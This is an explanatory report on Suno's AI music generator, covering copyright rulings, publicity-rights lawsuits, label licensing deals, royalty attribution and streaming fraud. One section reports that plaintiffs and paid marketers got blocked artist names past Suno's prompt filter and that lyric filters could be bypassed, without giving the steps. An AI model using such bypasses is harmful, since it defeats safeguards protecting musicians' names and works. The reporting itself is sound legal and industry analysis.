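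GEMA also chose world-famous hits, which are among the works a model is most likely to memorise because they appear online many times. Kai Welp, GEMA's general counsel, called the findings the "tip of the iceberg". He may be right, but six hits can't show what share of several million recordings Suno's models could reproduce. A songwriter whose only recording appeared once in the training set would probably get nothing recognisable back.

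#### Storage and responsibility

The court held that a model memorises a work when training puts the work's content into the parameters as well as extracting information from it. It inferred memorisation by comparing the songs with the outputs. In its view, a work can be present in probability values just as it can in an MP3 or JPEG file, which also discards detail. The court noted that the model gives identical probabilities for identical inputs, and that chance enters only afterwards, when the software selects from them. On this reasoning, even a copy that appears only once in 176 attempts was already in the model.

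A model gives almost every possible melody some tiny probability, so being able to produce a melody isn't enough to show that the model stores it. A better test would be whether training on "Big in Japan" made that tune far more likely. The court didn't put it that way, but it reached a similar conclusion by ruling out coincidence.

Suno's model was on servers in Germany, so the court found that there was an unlawful copy there. Under certain conditions, European law allows developers to copy works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. The judges said that keeping a work in a model's parameters goes beyond analysis, and that Suno also had no lawful access to the recordings because it had ripped them from YouTube. They also rejected Suno's fair use defence for the training in America.

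The judges also held Suno responsible for the outputs, because it had trained the models and the prompts did little to determine the music. German law gives rights holders control over services that let people reach a work whenever they choose. GEMA lost its argument that Suno was such a service, because a user may need 176 attempts to get a given song. TechnoLlama says GEMA's claim that Suno communicated the songs to the public therefore failed, but Reed Smith and PPC Land report that it succeeded under a more general right.

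The judges did the musical comparison themselves and refused Suno's requests for an expert. Suno will presumably complain about this if it appeals.

#### What the court ordered

The court ordered Suno to stop copying the six works for training in the United States, storing them in its models, offering those models in Germany and distributing arrangements of the songs. Each future violation could bring a fine of up to €250,000. Suno also owes damages for four of the works and must disclose how much it has used them since 1 July 2023 and what it earned from them. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno loses copyright infringement lawsuit brought by GEMA in Germany* reports that the court had not yet set the amount of damages.

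Guadamuz doesn't expect an American court to enforce the order about training in the United States. The Munich judges based their authority over that training on a German rule for collecting societies, which labels and publishers can't use. Suno has since retired both model versions in the case, so it can probably obey the rest of the order without changing v6, provided v6 doesn't contain the six works.

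Complete Music Update's *Songwriter AI victory in Europe as GEMA beats Suno in copyright lawsuit* suggests that Suno must now, in practice, either license GEMA's whole repertoire or stop using it. That probably goes too far, because the court inferred storage from outputs, song by song. GEMA would need similar evidence for each further work, although the ruling gives Suno a good reason to settle before GEMA looks for it.

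Suno responded that the judges had misunderstood both its technology and American law. Complete Music Update considered an appeal almost certain. The same court's theory of memorisation is already under review in Munich's higher regional court, where OpenAI is appealing against an earlier GEMA victory over song lyrics. In November 2025 the High Court in London found that Stable Diffusion, an image generator, does not store copies of its training images. Both findings can be right, since the Munich judges accepted that not every model memorises its training data.

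### Koda, SOCAN and Eminem's publisher

Koda's case in Copenhagen falls under the same European copyright directives as GEMA's, so the Danish court will probably face the same questions about memorisation and data mining, but it doesn't have to follow the Munich judges. Complete Music Update notes that collecting societies in much of continental Europe control the rights involved in AI training, while publishers are more likely to control them for British and American songs. So more claims could come from societies like Koda.

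SOCAN's case is in Canada's Federal Court, and Canadian law has no general fair use rule. Its nearest equivalent, fair dealing, covers only listed purposes such as research, private study and parody, so Suno would have to show that training a commercial product falls under one of them.

In the United States, a copyright suit over Eminem's songs followed in early November 2026. *Elvis Presley Enterprises claims Suno violated Tennessee's ELVIS Act* (So, 2026) attributes the suit to the rapper himself, but The Express Tribune (2026), in *Elvis Presley rights holders and Eminem's publisher sue AI music generator Suno*, identifies the plaintiff as his publisher. A publisher's suit would concern what Eminem wrote rather than how he sounds.

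### The right to a voice

Copyright wouldn't do much to protect Eminem's voice, because US law lets anyone imitate the sounds on a recording. Performers rely instead on the right of publicity, a set of state laws that generally give people control over the commercial use of their name, image, likeness and voice (Complete Music Update, 2026). Performers keep this right after selling a recording, unless they agree otherwise by contract.

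The best-known cases concern advertisements. In 1988 a federal appeals court ruled for Bette Midler after Ford hired one of her former backing singers to imitate her in a commercial. The court held that deliberately imitating a famous and distinctive voice to sell a product can be unlawful in California. Tom Waits won a similar case against the snack company Frito-Lay four years later. Neither advertiser had used the singer's own recording.

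Tennessee went further in 2024 with the Ensuring Likeness, Voice and Image Security Act, or ELVIS Act. It protects a voice that listeners can readily attribute to a particular person, whether the voice is real or simulated. It also covers companies that knowingly offer a tool whose primary purpose or function is to produce someone's voice or likeness without permission. These rights survive a performer's death, and heirs can retain them through continued commercial use.

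The Act applies to human imitators too. In November 2025 Johnny Cash's estate sued Coca-Cola over an advertisement whose makers had hired a tribute singer to sound as much like Cash as possible, according to Bloomberg Law's *Johnny Cash's Estate Sues Coke Over Ad Seeming to Use His Voice* (2025).

Suno differs somewhat from all of these defendants. Ford and Frito-Lay each chose one singer and made one commercial, whereas Suno sells a general tool and its users decide what to ask for. Suno can argue that its primary function is to make new songs, which would be a strong answer to the ELVIS Act's provision on tools. Its opponents will have a stronger case if they can show that Suno itself trades on particular singers' names and voices.

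### The Isbell class action

Jason Isbell and three other musicians make roughly that argument in their *Class Action Complaint* (2026), which they filed in Boston on 31 August. The others are David Lowery of Cracker and Camper Van Beethoven, the blues musician Guy Forsyth and the saxophonist Eduardo Calle. The four accuse Suno of building a product that uses musicians' names to call up their identities. The 84-page complaint makes no copyright claim, and they say they are not trying to prove that any output copies a recording. That choice is partly tactical, because federal copyright law can override a state claim that is really about copying a recording.

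The plaintiffs tested Suno by entering only musicians' names. For "jason isbell", Suno's v5 returned an Americana song with fingerpicked guitar and a clear male voice, along with a written description and a picture of a paper bell near a church, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Jason Isbell and David Lowery are suing Suno in a class action*. "Camper Van Beethoven" produced quirky late-1980s alternative rock with touches of accordion and fiddle, and "Ed Calle" produced Latin jazz with a saxophone and palm trees in the picture. The plaintiffs also tried about 20 other well-known artists. They argue that because they entered only a name, the model must store the musician's characteristics under that name.

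The tests don't quite prove this. When Suno's software expands the prompt into style cues, a language model trained on online text about Isbell could turn his name into "Americana, acoustic guitar, male vocals". The music model might then make the song without having learned who he is. Most of the descriptions in the complaint are about this detailed. To tell the two explanations apart, someone would have to enter Suno's written description without the name and ask listeners whether the new singer sounded just as much like Isbell.

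Research suggests that a music model can learn an artist's identity. *Ghost in the Encoder* reports that information identifying the artist can be read out of the internal values of a lyrics-to-song model, but that nobody has yet worked out how such models imitate artists. This doesn't settle whether Suno's models learn artists' identities. The company says it deliberately doesn't use artist names "as a category of training metadata". The plaintiffs say it paired names with recordings during training, and its records should show whether it did.

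It may not matter much legally where in the software the name takes effect, because the plaintiffs can call it a commercial use of the name if a paying customer enters a musician's name and gets a song meant to evoke that musician. Suno's best defence is probably that nobody owns a genre. The plaintiffs say they claim no right to stop anyone from making blues or country music, so they will have to show that listeners recognise a particular person. That could be hard to do for everyone in a class that they say may include millions of musicians.

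The suit also relies on Illinois's biometric privacy law, which requires written consent before a company collects a voiceprint, a set of measurements that can identify someone by voice. The plaintiffs say Suno recorded features such as pitch contours and breathing. A successful claim would be valuable to singers, because the law provides for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. But courts generally apply the law only to events that took place mainly in Illinois. The four plaintiffs live in Tennessee, Georgia, Texas and Florida, and they say in their complaint that Suno's conduct took place in Massachusetts. A group led by the songwriter David Woulard had already brought similar claims in Illinois in October 2025, alongside copyright claims.

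The case could also complicate Suno's licences, because the plaintiffs say a label's licence for a recording doesn't cover the performer's identity. Warner's deal lets its artists decide whether Suno may use their voices, but it doesn't give that choice to musicians outside the deal.

### The Presley suit

Elvis Presley Enterprises and other owners of Presley's rights sued Suno under the ELVIS Act and copyright law in federal court in Northern California on 6 November 2026. *Elvis-Verwalter verklagen nun auch Suno* (Schwarzkopp, 2026) reports that they had sued Anthropic about two weeks earlier. *Elvis Presley estate shakes up licensing, copyright lawsuit against AI music generator* (Henderson, 2026) reports that they submitted nearly 50 recorded examples that they say infringe Presley's likeness and their copyrights. They want damages, an order against further infringement and the destruction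 of unauthorised copies, including those in Suno's datasets.

This may be an easier case than Isbell's on one point, because almost everyone knows Presley's voice and a jury could listen to the examples and decide whether they hear him. It could also be harder, because thousands of people have imitated Presley for decades, and a song with a deep, quivering voice and 1950s guitar might remind listeners of him, his imitators or rockabilly in general. The copyright claims will depend on whether the examples copy particular songs, and a good impression of Presley singing something new wouldn't be enough.

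Suno answered by pointing to its filters on prompts and uploads, which it said it keeps strengthening.

### How well Suno's safeguards work

One of Suno's filters checks prompts for the names of artists, songs and albums. Others, which outside companies help to run, compare uploaded recordings and lyrics with existing works, to stop users from submitting a hit and asking for something similar. These checks address the method used by GEMA, whose staff entered complete lyrics and apparently got them past whatever screening Suno had at the time.

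The name filter has also changed, according to the Isbell complaint. It used to refuse a blocked name and ask the user to try again. Later it began replacing the name with related styles, so that "taylor swift" became a choice of pop, country, country pop and synth-pop. The plaintiffs take this as proof that Suno knows exactly whom the user means. That is true, but any filter has to recognise a name to block it. Their stronger evidence is that the filter let many names through, including all four of their own. They also got some blocked names past it, and say that marketers paid by Suno have published tutorials on doing so.

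People who are suing Suno ran these tests and chose which examples to show. *Bob's Confetti*, which is more independent, found that the lyric filters of commercial generators, including Suno's, could be bypassed, and that models had linked the sound of lyrics to songs they had memorised. A filter that compares only written words may therefore miss a prompt that still leads to the song.

Suno's Voices feature, which lets paying users save a voice and use it in other songs, raises a different problem. Anyone who uploads a recording of a voice must first agree to let Suno process biometric data. But the plaintiffs prompted Suno with the name of the country trio The Chicks, saved a voice from the resulting song, and had it sing advertising jingles for Ford and the restaurant chain Popeyes, without needing consent from anyone in The Chicks. If listeners recognised the singers, this would come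 very close to what Ford did to Midler, although here the plaintiffs made the jingles themselves.

Better filters could make copying rarer, but they wouldn't remove a song from the model. Under the Munich ruling, Suno would still be storing an unlawful copy on its German servers even if no user could get it out. Stricter screening can also block honest users, such as a songwriter trying a new arrangement of her own published lyrics.

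Six days after the Munich ruling, Shulman defended Suno's approach in *How We're Building the Future of Music Responsibly* (2026). MusicRadar's *We have "a clear set of principles"* treated the post as an attempt to limit the damage to Suno's reputation. The tests in the Isbell complaint used the older models, so they don't show how v6 behaves. An outside researcher could learn a lot by giving v6 a few hundred artists' names and famous lyrics, along with invented names and new lyrics for comparison, and publishing every result.

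## How the licensing deals work and who gets paid

Suno signed three licensing agreements before it launched v6: with Warner in November 2025, with BMG on 12 August 2026, and with Believe and its self-release service TuneCore on 8 September. None of the companies has published a contract or a price. In their announcements, they explain fairly well which music each deal covers and what Suno gave up to get it, but not how subscribers' money is meant to reach musicians.

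### What each deal covers

The Warner agreement ended a lawsuit, so it dealt with past training as well as future models. In the press release, which appears in Barchart's *Warner Music Group and Suno Forge Groundbreaking Partnership*, Kyncl said that for AI to be good for artists, AI companies must commit to licensed models, reflect the value of music "on and off platform", and let artists and songwriters opt in before using their names, voices or compositions in new AI songs. As part of the deal, Suno bought Songkick, a concert-discovery service, from Warner.

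BMG licensed both recordings and compositions to Suno, from a catalogue of more than three million works by artists such as Tina Turner and Paul Simon, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno inks global licensing deal with BMG*. BMG said the agreement also settled Suno's "prior use" of its music, and its parent company, Bertelsmann, repeated this in *BMG and Suno Forge AI Music Alliance* (2026). BMG's artists can apparently stay out of the new arrangement, but BMG has settled over past use whether or not they join. BMG promised compensation to those "who choose to participate" and didn't say whether anyone else would get part of the settlement.

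Under Believe's deal with Suno, music from participating artists and labels goes into Suno's models, and songs made with those models become eligible for distribution through Believe and TuneCore, according to Music Week's *Suno rolls out new generation of AI music models*. Five months earlier, Believe had refused to distribute Suno songs. In *A New Partnership with Believe and TuneCore*, Shulman (2026) attributed the change to "many candid conversations" and shared values. TuneCore also stands to gain, because it makes its money from people who release their own music, and Suno has millions of potential customers for it.

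| | Warner | BMG | Believe and TuneCore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music covered | Recordings that Warner selects; compositions if writers opt in | Recordings and compositions | Music from participating artists and labels |
| Past training | Settled with the lawsuit | Settled | Not mentioned in the announcements |
| What artists opt into | Use of name, image, likeness, voice and compositions in new AI songs | "Participation", which BMG hasn't defined | New products, and apparently inclusion in the models |
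| Other terms | Limits on downloads; sale of Songkick | Joint work on new products | Distribution of songs made with the new models |

### Limits on downloads

Warner's most visible gain was a restriction on downloads from Suno. According to RAMP's *Warner Music Group & Suno Ink Partnership*, the November 2025 terms would let free users play and share their songs but not download them. Subscribers would have a monthly download limit and could pay for more.

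Suno softened this slightly when it published the details in *An update to our downloads policy and Terms of Service* (2026). Since 3 September a free account has come with seven trial downloads, which never renew. Pro subscribers get 20 a month and Premier subscribers 60. Neither plan had a limit before, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno limits Pro subscribers to 20 song downloads per month*. Under the rules in Suno's *Upcoming Changes FAQ*, a song and all its separate parts count as one download, and unused downloads don't carry over. Trial downloads are for personal use only, while subscribers can sell the songs they download.

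Suno says the limits will make it harder for "bad actors" to export music in bulk. They will inconvenience anyone who does this from an ordinary account, but they still allow a lot of downloads in total. Pro costs $8 to $10 a month and Premier $24 to $30, and the average subscriber pays about $12.50, which implies that 72 to 88 percent of subscribers are on Pro. Most subscribers presumably won't come close to using their full allowance, but if all two million did, they could download 50 to 62 million songs a month, or roughly a quarter of everything Suno's users make.

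The bigger weakness is Suno Studio, the editing program that comes with Premier. Suno exempted it from the limits to protect professional users. Someone who wanted 1,000 songs a month would need 50 Pro accounts, costing at least $400, but could perhaps get them through Studio with one $30 Premier account. Suno hasn't said whether it has other ways to stop this.

### Who consents to what

Companies and artists use "opt-in" for two different decisions. One is whether a company may train a model on a recording. The other is whether a product may use a particular person's name, voice or song.

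Warner decides whether to license recordings for training, and its artists decide whether to take part in products built around them. Suno's announcement of the deal lists what needs an artist's agreement, and training isn't on the list. The label owns the recordings, so it can usually license them without asking the singer, unless her contract says otherwise. If a Warner singer refuses to take part, Suno can't offer fans a product built around her, but v6 can still learn from the way she sings if Warner has supplied her albums. The list isn't entirely settled, since Kyncl left out compositions when he repeated it to investors in February 2026.

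BMG's position is less clear. Its announcement could mean that artists must opt in both to training and to new products, or only to new products. Schmahl, in *Suno x BMG*, reads it as covering both, which would be a much stronger protection than Warner's. An artist would have to ask BMG which reading is correct.

Believe seems to let artists and labels choose separately whether their music goes into the models and whether to take part in new products. It says the music in the models comes from "participating" artists and labels, and then says that they can opt in to new products. Believe would find it hard not to offer these choices at TuneCore, whose customers generally own their recordings. Labels that use Believe may well decide for their artists.

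Brody told Music Business Worldwide that the partnerships are meant to build new products, not to acquire training data. That may be Suno's view, but it also suits its legal defence, because paying for training data would support the labels' claim to lost licence fees.

### From a subscription to a musician

Brody wouldn't discuss the terms of Suno's revenue sharing. Warner's finance chief, Armin Zerza, told investors in February 2026 that Suno's payments vary with consumption, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno's revenue opportunity, $1.65bn M&A spending power, and TikTok*. He didn't explain what counts as consumption on a service where people mostly make songs. It could be the number of subscribers, songs generated or songs played.

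The following figures are an illustration, not an estimate. Suno's annual revenue of $300 million works out to $150 a year for each of its two million subscribers. If rights holders received 10 percent, they would get $15 per subscriber, or $30 million. If $12 of that $15 went to the owners of recordings and $3 to the owners of compositions, and record labels passed a quarter of their share to performers, the performers would split $3 of each $150. A label could also keep a performer's share until it had recovered her advance.

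How the money is divided matters even more than these percentages. The table compares a star with a little-known singer, each with 40 recordings. It assumes that the partners have licensed 10 million recordings and divides the whole $30 million, before deductions. After the deductions above, the performer would receive a fifth of each amount.

| Method | Star | Little-known singer |
|---|---|---|
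| Equal payment for every licensed recording | $120 | $120 |
| Equal payment to 2,000 musicians who opt in | $15,000 | $15,000, or nothing if she stays out |
| Payment by influence, with half going to the top 1 percent of recordings | $6,000 | $61 |

Dividing the money by catalogue size favours large companies, because tiny payments for millions of recordings add up for a label but not for a singer. An opt-in pool pays noticeable sums only while few people join. With 20,000 musicians, each would get $1,500. It would also leave out artists whose recordings trained the model but who didn't want their names on a product. Payment by influence seems fairest because it rewards the music the model relies on, but it requires measuring that influence first.

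Payments of this size would hardly affect Warner. Boles (2026) reports in *YouTube paid Warner Music about $1bn in fiscal 2026* that Warner's revenue was $7.437 billion for the year to 30 September. If Warner received the entire $30 million, it would be 0.4 percent of that revenue. Kyncl told investors that TikTok, which brings in a low single-digit percentage of revenue, is not "material to our fortunes every day".

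In the same call, however, Zerza forecast "material" growth from the Suno partnership starting in fiscal 2027 (from October 2026). To make up even 1 percent of Warner's revenue, Suno's payments to Warner alone would have to equal a quarter of what Suno was earning in February, or 10 percent of Suno's revenue if it grew to two and a half times that size. Suno has grown fast enough to make the second scenario possible. Zerza also expects the average music customer to spend more as services become interactive, though Suno's revenue per subscriber had been falling.

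### Whether anyone can measure influence

In June 2026 Warner agreed to buy Sureel AI, a company whose technology is meant to help artists and songwriters get credited and paid when AI uses their work, according to RTTNews' *Warner Music Group To Buy Sureel AI*. The purchase suggests that Warner is serious about paying artists according to how much their work influences AI output, although influence is hard to define.

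A natural definition compares the model with one that never had the recording:

$$I_i(y)=\log p_{D}(y)-\log p_{D\setminus i}(y)$$

Here *y* is a generated song, *D* is the full training set, and *D∖i* is that set without recording *i*. If removing a soul record makes the generated song less likely, the record had a positive influence on it. Measuring this exactly means training a new model for each of ten million recordings, which would be too expensive. Each recording's effect would also be tiny, and hard to distinguish from the random differences between models trained on identical data.

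Duplicates cause another problem. If the training set contains both a hit and its remastered version, removing either one changes almost nothing, because the model can still learn the song from the other. Both would get a score near zero, even if the song had shaped thousands of outputs.

The standard solution is the Shapley value, from game theory. It is the average difference a contributor makes when contributors are added one at a time, in every possible order. The two versions of the hit would then split the credit. For *n* contributors, the calculation requires a model for each of the 2ⁿ possible combinations. Three partners require eight models, so Suno could in principle work out how much Warner, BMG and Believe each contribute to v6. An exact calculation for a few thousand artists is impossible.

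Some methods use less computation by estimating a recording's effect on a generated song without retraining the model. For example, they check whether training on each would move the model's parameters in the same direction. Others measure how alike the two sound. Similarity is easy to compute, but payments based on it can go to the wrong person. A generated ballad might resemble a famous singer in Warner's catalogue even though the model learned that style mostly from dozens of obscure singers.

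Influence can be estimated, probably better for whole catalogues than for individual musicians, but a royalty based on it would depend heavily on the method. If the purchase goes through, Warner will own the measuring tool and collect some of the money, so other rights holders would have good reason to want an independent check.

### Why Warner settled early

Kyncl ran YouTube's business side from 2010 to 2022, when music companies were suing it too, and this evidently shaped his view of Suno. Music Business Worldwide's *Robert Kyncl justifies Suno deal* quotes him telling Semafor's *Mixed Signals* podcast in August 2026 that the industry should embrace an AI service that has an audience and is willing to "go legit". He argued that users don't care about lawsuits, and that if Universal and Sony shut Suno down, its users would move to something else, perhaps an unlicensed open-source model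 in a place where labels can't reach it.

That danger is real, given how close the best open song generators have come to Suno's older models. But those generators also weaken the commercial case for the deal, because if people can get similar songs free, Suno can't raise its prices very much and will have less revenue to share.

There are good reasons to compare Suno with YouTube. YouTube paid Warner an estimated $1.04 billion in fiscal 2026, about 14 percent of Warner's revenue, so a company that labels once sued can become one of their best customers. However, YouTube can usually identify the recording in a video and pay its owner, whereas most Suno songs don't contain any particular recording. Kyncl acknowledged that AI modifies music, while YouTube users only attached it to something else, and said the safeguards therefore have to be "really strict".

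Settling early also protected Warner against losing in court. If Judge Saylor decides that training is fair use, Suno will no longer need American labels' permission for it. If Universal and Sony win, they can probably demand better terms than Warner got. Warner might also benefit from that when its licence comes up for renewal, though the renewal date is not public.

Shares in Suno may have been another incentive for Warner. Music Business Worldwide "hears" that Warner received some, which neither company has confirmed. Investors valued Suno at $2.45 billion in the month of the settlement and $5.4 billion seven months later, so a hypothetical 1 percent stake would have risen from $24.5 million to $54 million, ignoring any dilution from the new investment. That gain of $29.5 million is almost as much as the whole illustrative pool would pay out in a year. A revenue share doesn't automatically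 include gains on stock, so whether artists would receive any of the money depends on Warner, which credited artists with part of the proceeds when it sold its Spotify shares in 2018.

### Universal's walled garden

Universal wants AI songs to stay inside the service that made them. Udio, Suno's smaller rival, agreed to this when it settled with Universal in October 2025. Udio stopped its users from downloading their own tracks, and many left in frustration, according to an Associated Press article in Newsday. Udio's chief executive, Andrew Sanchez, said he was optimistic about a new product in which fans rework music by artists who agree to it.

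Warner settled with Udio a month later in a deal that covered recordings and publishing, as Bloomberg Government's *Warner Music Ends IP Suit With AI Song Generator Udio* (2025) reported. Merlin, which represents independent labels, has also signed with Udio. Sony has not settled with Suno or Udio.

Udio had less power to refuse. It employed about 25 people in early 2026 and had raised much less money than Suno. Brandon Butler, a copyright lawyer who directs the advocacy group Re:Create, told the AP that a company with fewer backers is less able to bear the risk of a lawsuit. He thought Suno's investors would push it to look for revenue and would make compromise less attractive.

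Udio agreed to replace its general song generator with remixes in a walled garden, while Suno proposes to add such remixes to its existing generator, according to Complete Music Update. This is presumably why Universal signed with Udio and is still suing Suno. Michigan Public's *The grueling fight over who profits from AI music* (2026) reports that Universal has also given artists a choice about whether AI is trained on their music. Warner has not announced that choice for its deal with Suno.

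The walled garden is safer for labels. A song that can't leave Udio can't compete with Universal's recordings on Spotify, though it can still take up listeners' time. It is much worse for users, as the departures from Udio showed. Someone who has written lyrics for a wedding wants to keep the song, and a rapper who uses AI for a chorus needs the file. Suno's download limits are a compromise that keeps these people as customers but doesn't give Universal what it asked for.

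### The musicians' union

The American Federation of Musicians (AFM), a union representing tens of thousands of musicians in the United States and Canada, sued Universal and Warner in New York in June 2026. Its members include session musicians, who play on other people's records and usually have no royalty contract with the label. They wouldn't benefit from an opt-in for famous artists.

The AFM's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed on 24 July, relies on a "new use" clause in the union's labour agreement with the labels. When a company uses a recording for a purpose the agreement doesn't cover, it must pay the musicians who played on it and tell the union which recording it was, who played and who received the licence. The clause covers recordings made as far back as 1954. The AFM says that AI training is a new use, that thousands of the licensed recordings fall under the agreement,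 and that the labels have neither paid nor provided a list.

The union doesn't have the settlements, so it relies largely on press releases and news reports to allege, "on information and belief", that Suno and Udio paid for past infringement and will keep paying. It makes effective use of the labels' own words from 2024, when they accused the same two companies of flooding the market with machine-made music that would dilute artists' royalties.

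Universal answered that the clause is "a rate-conversion provision, not an open-ended royalty provision", according to Music Business Worldwide's *US musicians' union files amended lawsuit against Universal and Warner*. On this reading, the clause applies only where another AFM agreement already sets a price. If a label licenses a 1975 recording for a film, for example, the bass player gets what the union's film agreement would pay for that session. No equivalent agreement exists for training an AI model.

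The wording gives Universal some support, because the clause bases payment on the agreement that would apply if the musicians had made the recording for the new purpose. But the clause also requires the labels to notify the union, which makes sense even if no price has been set. The AFM could conceivably lose its claim for payment and still obtain the list. Warner's list would show outsiders which of its union recordings it licensed to Suno.

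Warner accused the union of trying to "place a judicial thumb on the negotiation scales". The union and the labels are negotiating their next labour agreement, with AI as the main subject, so the suit does put pressure on the labels, but the union may still be right about the contract. Judge Edgardo Ramos allowed both companies to ask for dismissal, and their written arguments were due to finish on 11 September. An agreement in the labour talks might set a rate for AI training sooner than a judgment would.

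### Paid remixes by fans

Brody calls the products that Shulman promised artists "phase two" of the partnerships. Fans would change the words or style of a participating artist's song and share the result, and the artist would be paid. Gatie, the singer-songwriter who makes demos with Suno, already lets fans remix his music there. He told Axios that this could be a great benefit for artists "if there is a way to monetize it", so he evidently isn't earning much from the remixes yet.

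Remixes avoid most of the difficulty of measuring influence. If a fan chooses Gatie's song, Suno knows whose song it is and can count how often people use it. Udio's planned version, reportedly called Starstruck, would require users to pick an artist and a recording before making anything, and the rights holders would own the results, according to news reports that the AFM cites. Suno's subscribers currently keep the commercial rights to songs they download, but Suno hasn't said whether that will apply to remixes.

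Getting permission could be harder than arranging payment. A remix with new words changes the composition, so the songwriters have to agree as well as the singer. A Warner singer who opts in could still be unable to offer her biggest hit for such remixes if Universal or Sony publishes it.

Suno will also have competitors with better access to fans. Spotify is developing a tool that lets users remix licensed songs and share the remixes within Spotify, according to *Suno releases new AI music models in partnership with Warner Music, BMG*, a Reuters report published by KSL. Kyncl expects streaming services to include AI tools for making music in the more expensive subscriptions they are planning for devoted fans. Warner would earn from remixes on either Suno or Spotify, so its interest in remixing extends beyond Suno.

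### Whether the deals are a blueprint

Shulman's word "blueprint" implies that others can follow the design, and in one sense they already have. Warner also has agreements with Udio, Stability and Klay, and all four deals involve licensed music and some choice for artists. Believe was a determined opponent but changed its mind within months. BMG may soon bring in more music through its merger with Concord, one of the publishers suing Anthropic. The companies expected to complete the merger by the end of 2026, but they haven't said whether Suno's licence will extend to Concord's catalogue.

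Most of the music industry by size has not signed with Suno, including Universal and Sony, the two largest rights holders in both recordings and songs. Universal prefers a different design. GEMA, Koda, SOCAN and Round Hill are in court with Suno. The deals are also difficult to copy because their terms are confidential. A small AI company can't tell what a licence should cost, and an independent label can't tell whether it is being offered less than Warner got.

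There is even less evidence about payment. Axios' *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters set to grow* reports that Kyncl told his staff in September that Warner's artists and songwriters "will share" in the revenue from Suno's subscribers. Believe said artists who consent "will be compensated", and Shulman said they would "get paid when they do". None of these statements includes an amount or a date. ArtistDirect's *Suno Launches v6 AI Music Models with Licensed Catalogs* (2026) reports that the labels receive a portion of revenue from the first day and decide how to distribute it. That would be normal in the music business, but the article may not be reliable, because it gets the date of the Believe deal wrong by a year.

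Warner's results for the last three months of 2026 will be the first to cover a full quarter of v6. It published its results for the same months of 2025 in early February this year. Any payment from Suno in the new accounts would show what Warner had received, but musicians would have to wait for their own royalty statements to find out how much it had passed on.

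## What AI songs do to streaming payments

Musicians with no connection to Suno can still lose money to the songs people make with it, because most streaming services pay everyone from the same pool of money. The loss depends on how often people or machines play AI songs, and hardly at all on how many exist. Deezer, a French streaming service, publishes the most detailed figures. Fully AI tracks make up half of its new music on the busiest days but only 1 to 3 percent of its streams, and Deezer judges most of those streams to be fake.

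### How the pool divides the money

The usual system is a pro-rata pool. A service adds up a month's subscription money, keeps its cut, and divides the rest according to each recording's share of total streams. Suppose $1 million remains for the owners of recordings, and subscribers streamed songs 100 million times. Each stream earns 1 cent. If AI songs add another 5 million streams and nobody new subscribes, the same $1 million covers 105 million streams, and the rate falls to about 0.95 cents. A singer with 200,000 streams would bring in $1,905 instead of $2,000.

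With *H* streams of human music and *A* streams of AI music, the fraction that human artists lose as a group is

$$\text{loss}=\frac{A}{H+A}=\frac{5}{105}\approx 4.8\%$$

This equals the AI songs' share of all paid streams. The result is similar if people play AI songs instead of human ones. The total stays at 100 million streams, AI songs take 5 percent of the money, and the rate stays at 1 cent. But the loss falls only on the artists whose listeners switched, whereas added streams slightly reduce every artist's pay.

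AI songs could also add money to the pool. If someone subscribed only to hear AI lullabies and played few of them, her fee would add more than her listening took out. Songs that nobody plays take nothing from the pool, though a service still has to store them and keep them from cluttering its search results.

### How streaming fraud works

Someone who wants to cheat the royalty pool uploads tracks through a distributor, opens many accounts and has software play the tracks around the clock. The US law firm Venable (2026) points out that streaming is especially vulnerable to this because services divide pooled money according to signals of use, which can be faked.

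Most services count a play after 30 seconds, so one account can generate up to 86,400 plays in a 30-day month. At half a cent each, those plays would earn $432 from a subscription that costs about $11. The difference comes out of other subscribers' fees. Some people in the industry prefer "user-centric" payment, which divides each subscriber's fee only among the artists that person played, so a fake account could never earn more than it cost.

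The best-documented case began before AI music was good. In September 2024 federal prosecutors in New York charged Michael Smith, a North Carolina musician, with taking more than $10 million in royalties this way. According to the indictment, Smith calculated in 2017 that 1,040 accounts playing 636 songs a day each would produce 661,440 streams a day, worth about $1.2 million a year. If those streams went to only ten songs, each would get about 66,000 plays a day, which any service would notice. Smith needed far more songs, and prosecutors say he obtained hundreds of thousands from the head of an AI music company. Spread across 100,000 tracks, the same streams come to fewer than seven a day each, so every track looks like an obscure song with a few fans.

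AI therefore contributes to fraud mainly by providing a cheap supply of songs, which lets fraudsters spread fake plays widely enough to avoid detection. Services can limit this by requiring a minimum number of plays per track. In 2024 Spotify stopped paying recording royalties on tracks with fewer than 1,000 streams in the previous 12 months. But Smith's accounts could have produced 241 million plays a year, enough in principle to bring 241,000 tracks to that threshold.

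### What Deezer has measured

Since January 2025, Deezer has used software to search new recordings for traces that AI models leave in the sound. Deezer counts a track as AI music only if AI generated all of it. The table combines figures from StereoNET's *AI music now accounts for half of Deezer uploads* and Music Business Worldwide's *Deezer* (2026). The last column is calculated from the other two.

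| Date | Fully AI tracks per day | Share of daily uploads | All other tracks per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10,000 | Not given | Not given |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | About 94,000 |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | About 95,000 |
| June 2026 | 90,000 | Over 50% on peak days | Roughly 90,000 or more |

Uploads of human-made music have hardly changed in 2026, so AI songs seem to be adding to human ones rather than replacing them. The labels' second complaint against Suno cites the 50 percent figure, but Deezer (2026) states in its notes that this figure applies to peak days in June.

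Deezer's running total is harder to reconcile with its daily counts. Wendel (2026), in the Deezer press release *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, puts the total at more than 42 million AI tracks between January 2025 and August 2026. Deezer tagged 13.4 million in 2025, which leaves nearly 29 million for the next eight months. That is about 118,000 a day, well above the peak of 90,000 it reported receiving. Perhaps the software also flagged older tracks as it improved, but the company doesn't explain the difference.

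The daily figure is also rough evidence that Shulman is right when he replies that most Suno songs never leave Suno. Even if every AI track Deezer receives came from Suno, only about one in 78 of the seven million songs made there each day would reach Deezer. But that share is still enough to nearly double the number of new songs delivered to a streaming service.

Fully AI tracks account for between 1 and 3 percent of Deezer's streams. Deezer judged up to 85 percent of those streams fraudulent in 2025, compared with 8 percent across its whole catalogue. It excludes fraudulent streams from royalties whether or not AI made the song. On these figures, AI songs account for between 0.2 and 0.5 percent of the streams Deezer pays for, so they would receive at most about $5,000 of a $1 million pool. If Deezer caught none of the fraud on AI tracks, they could receive around $30,000.

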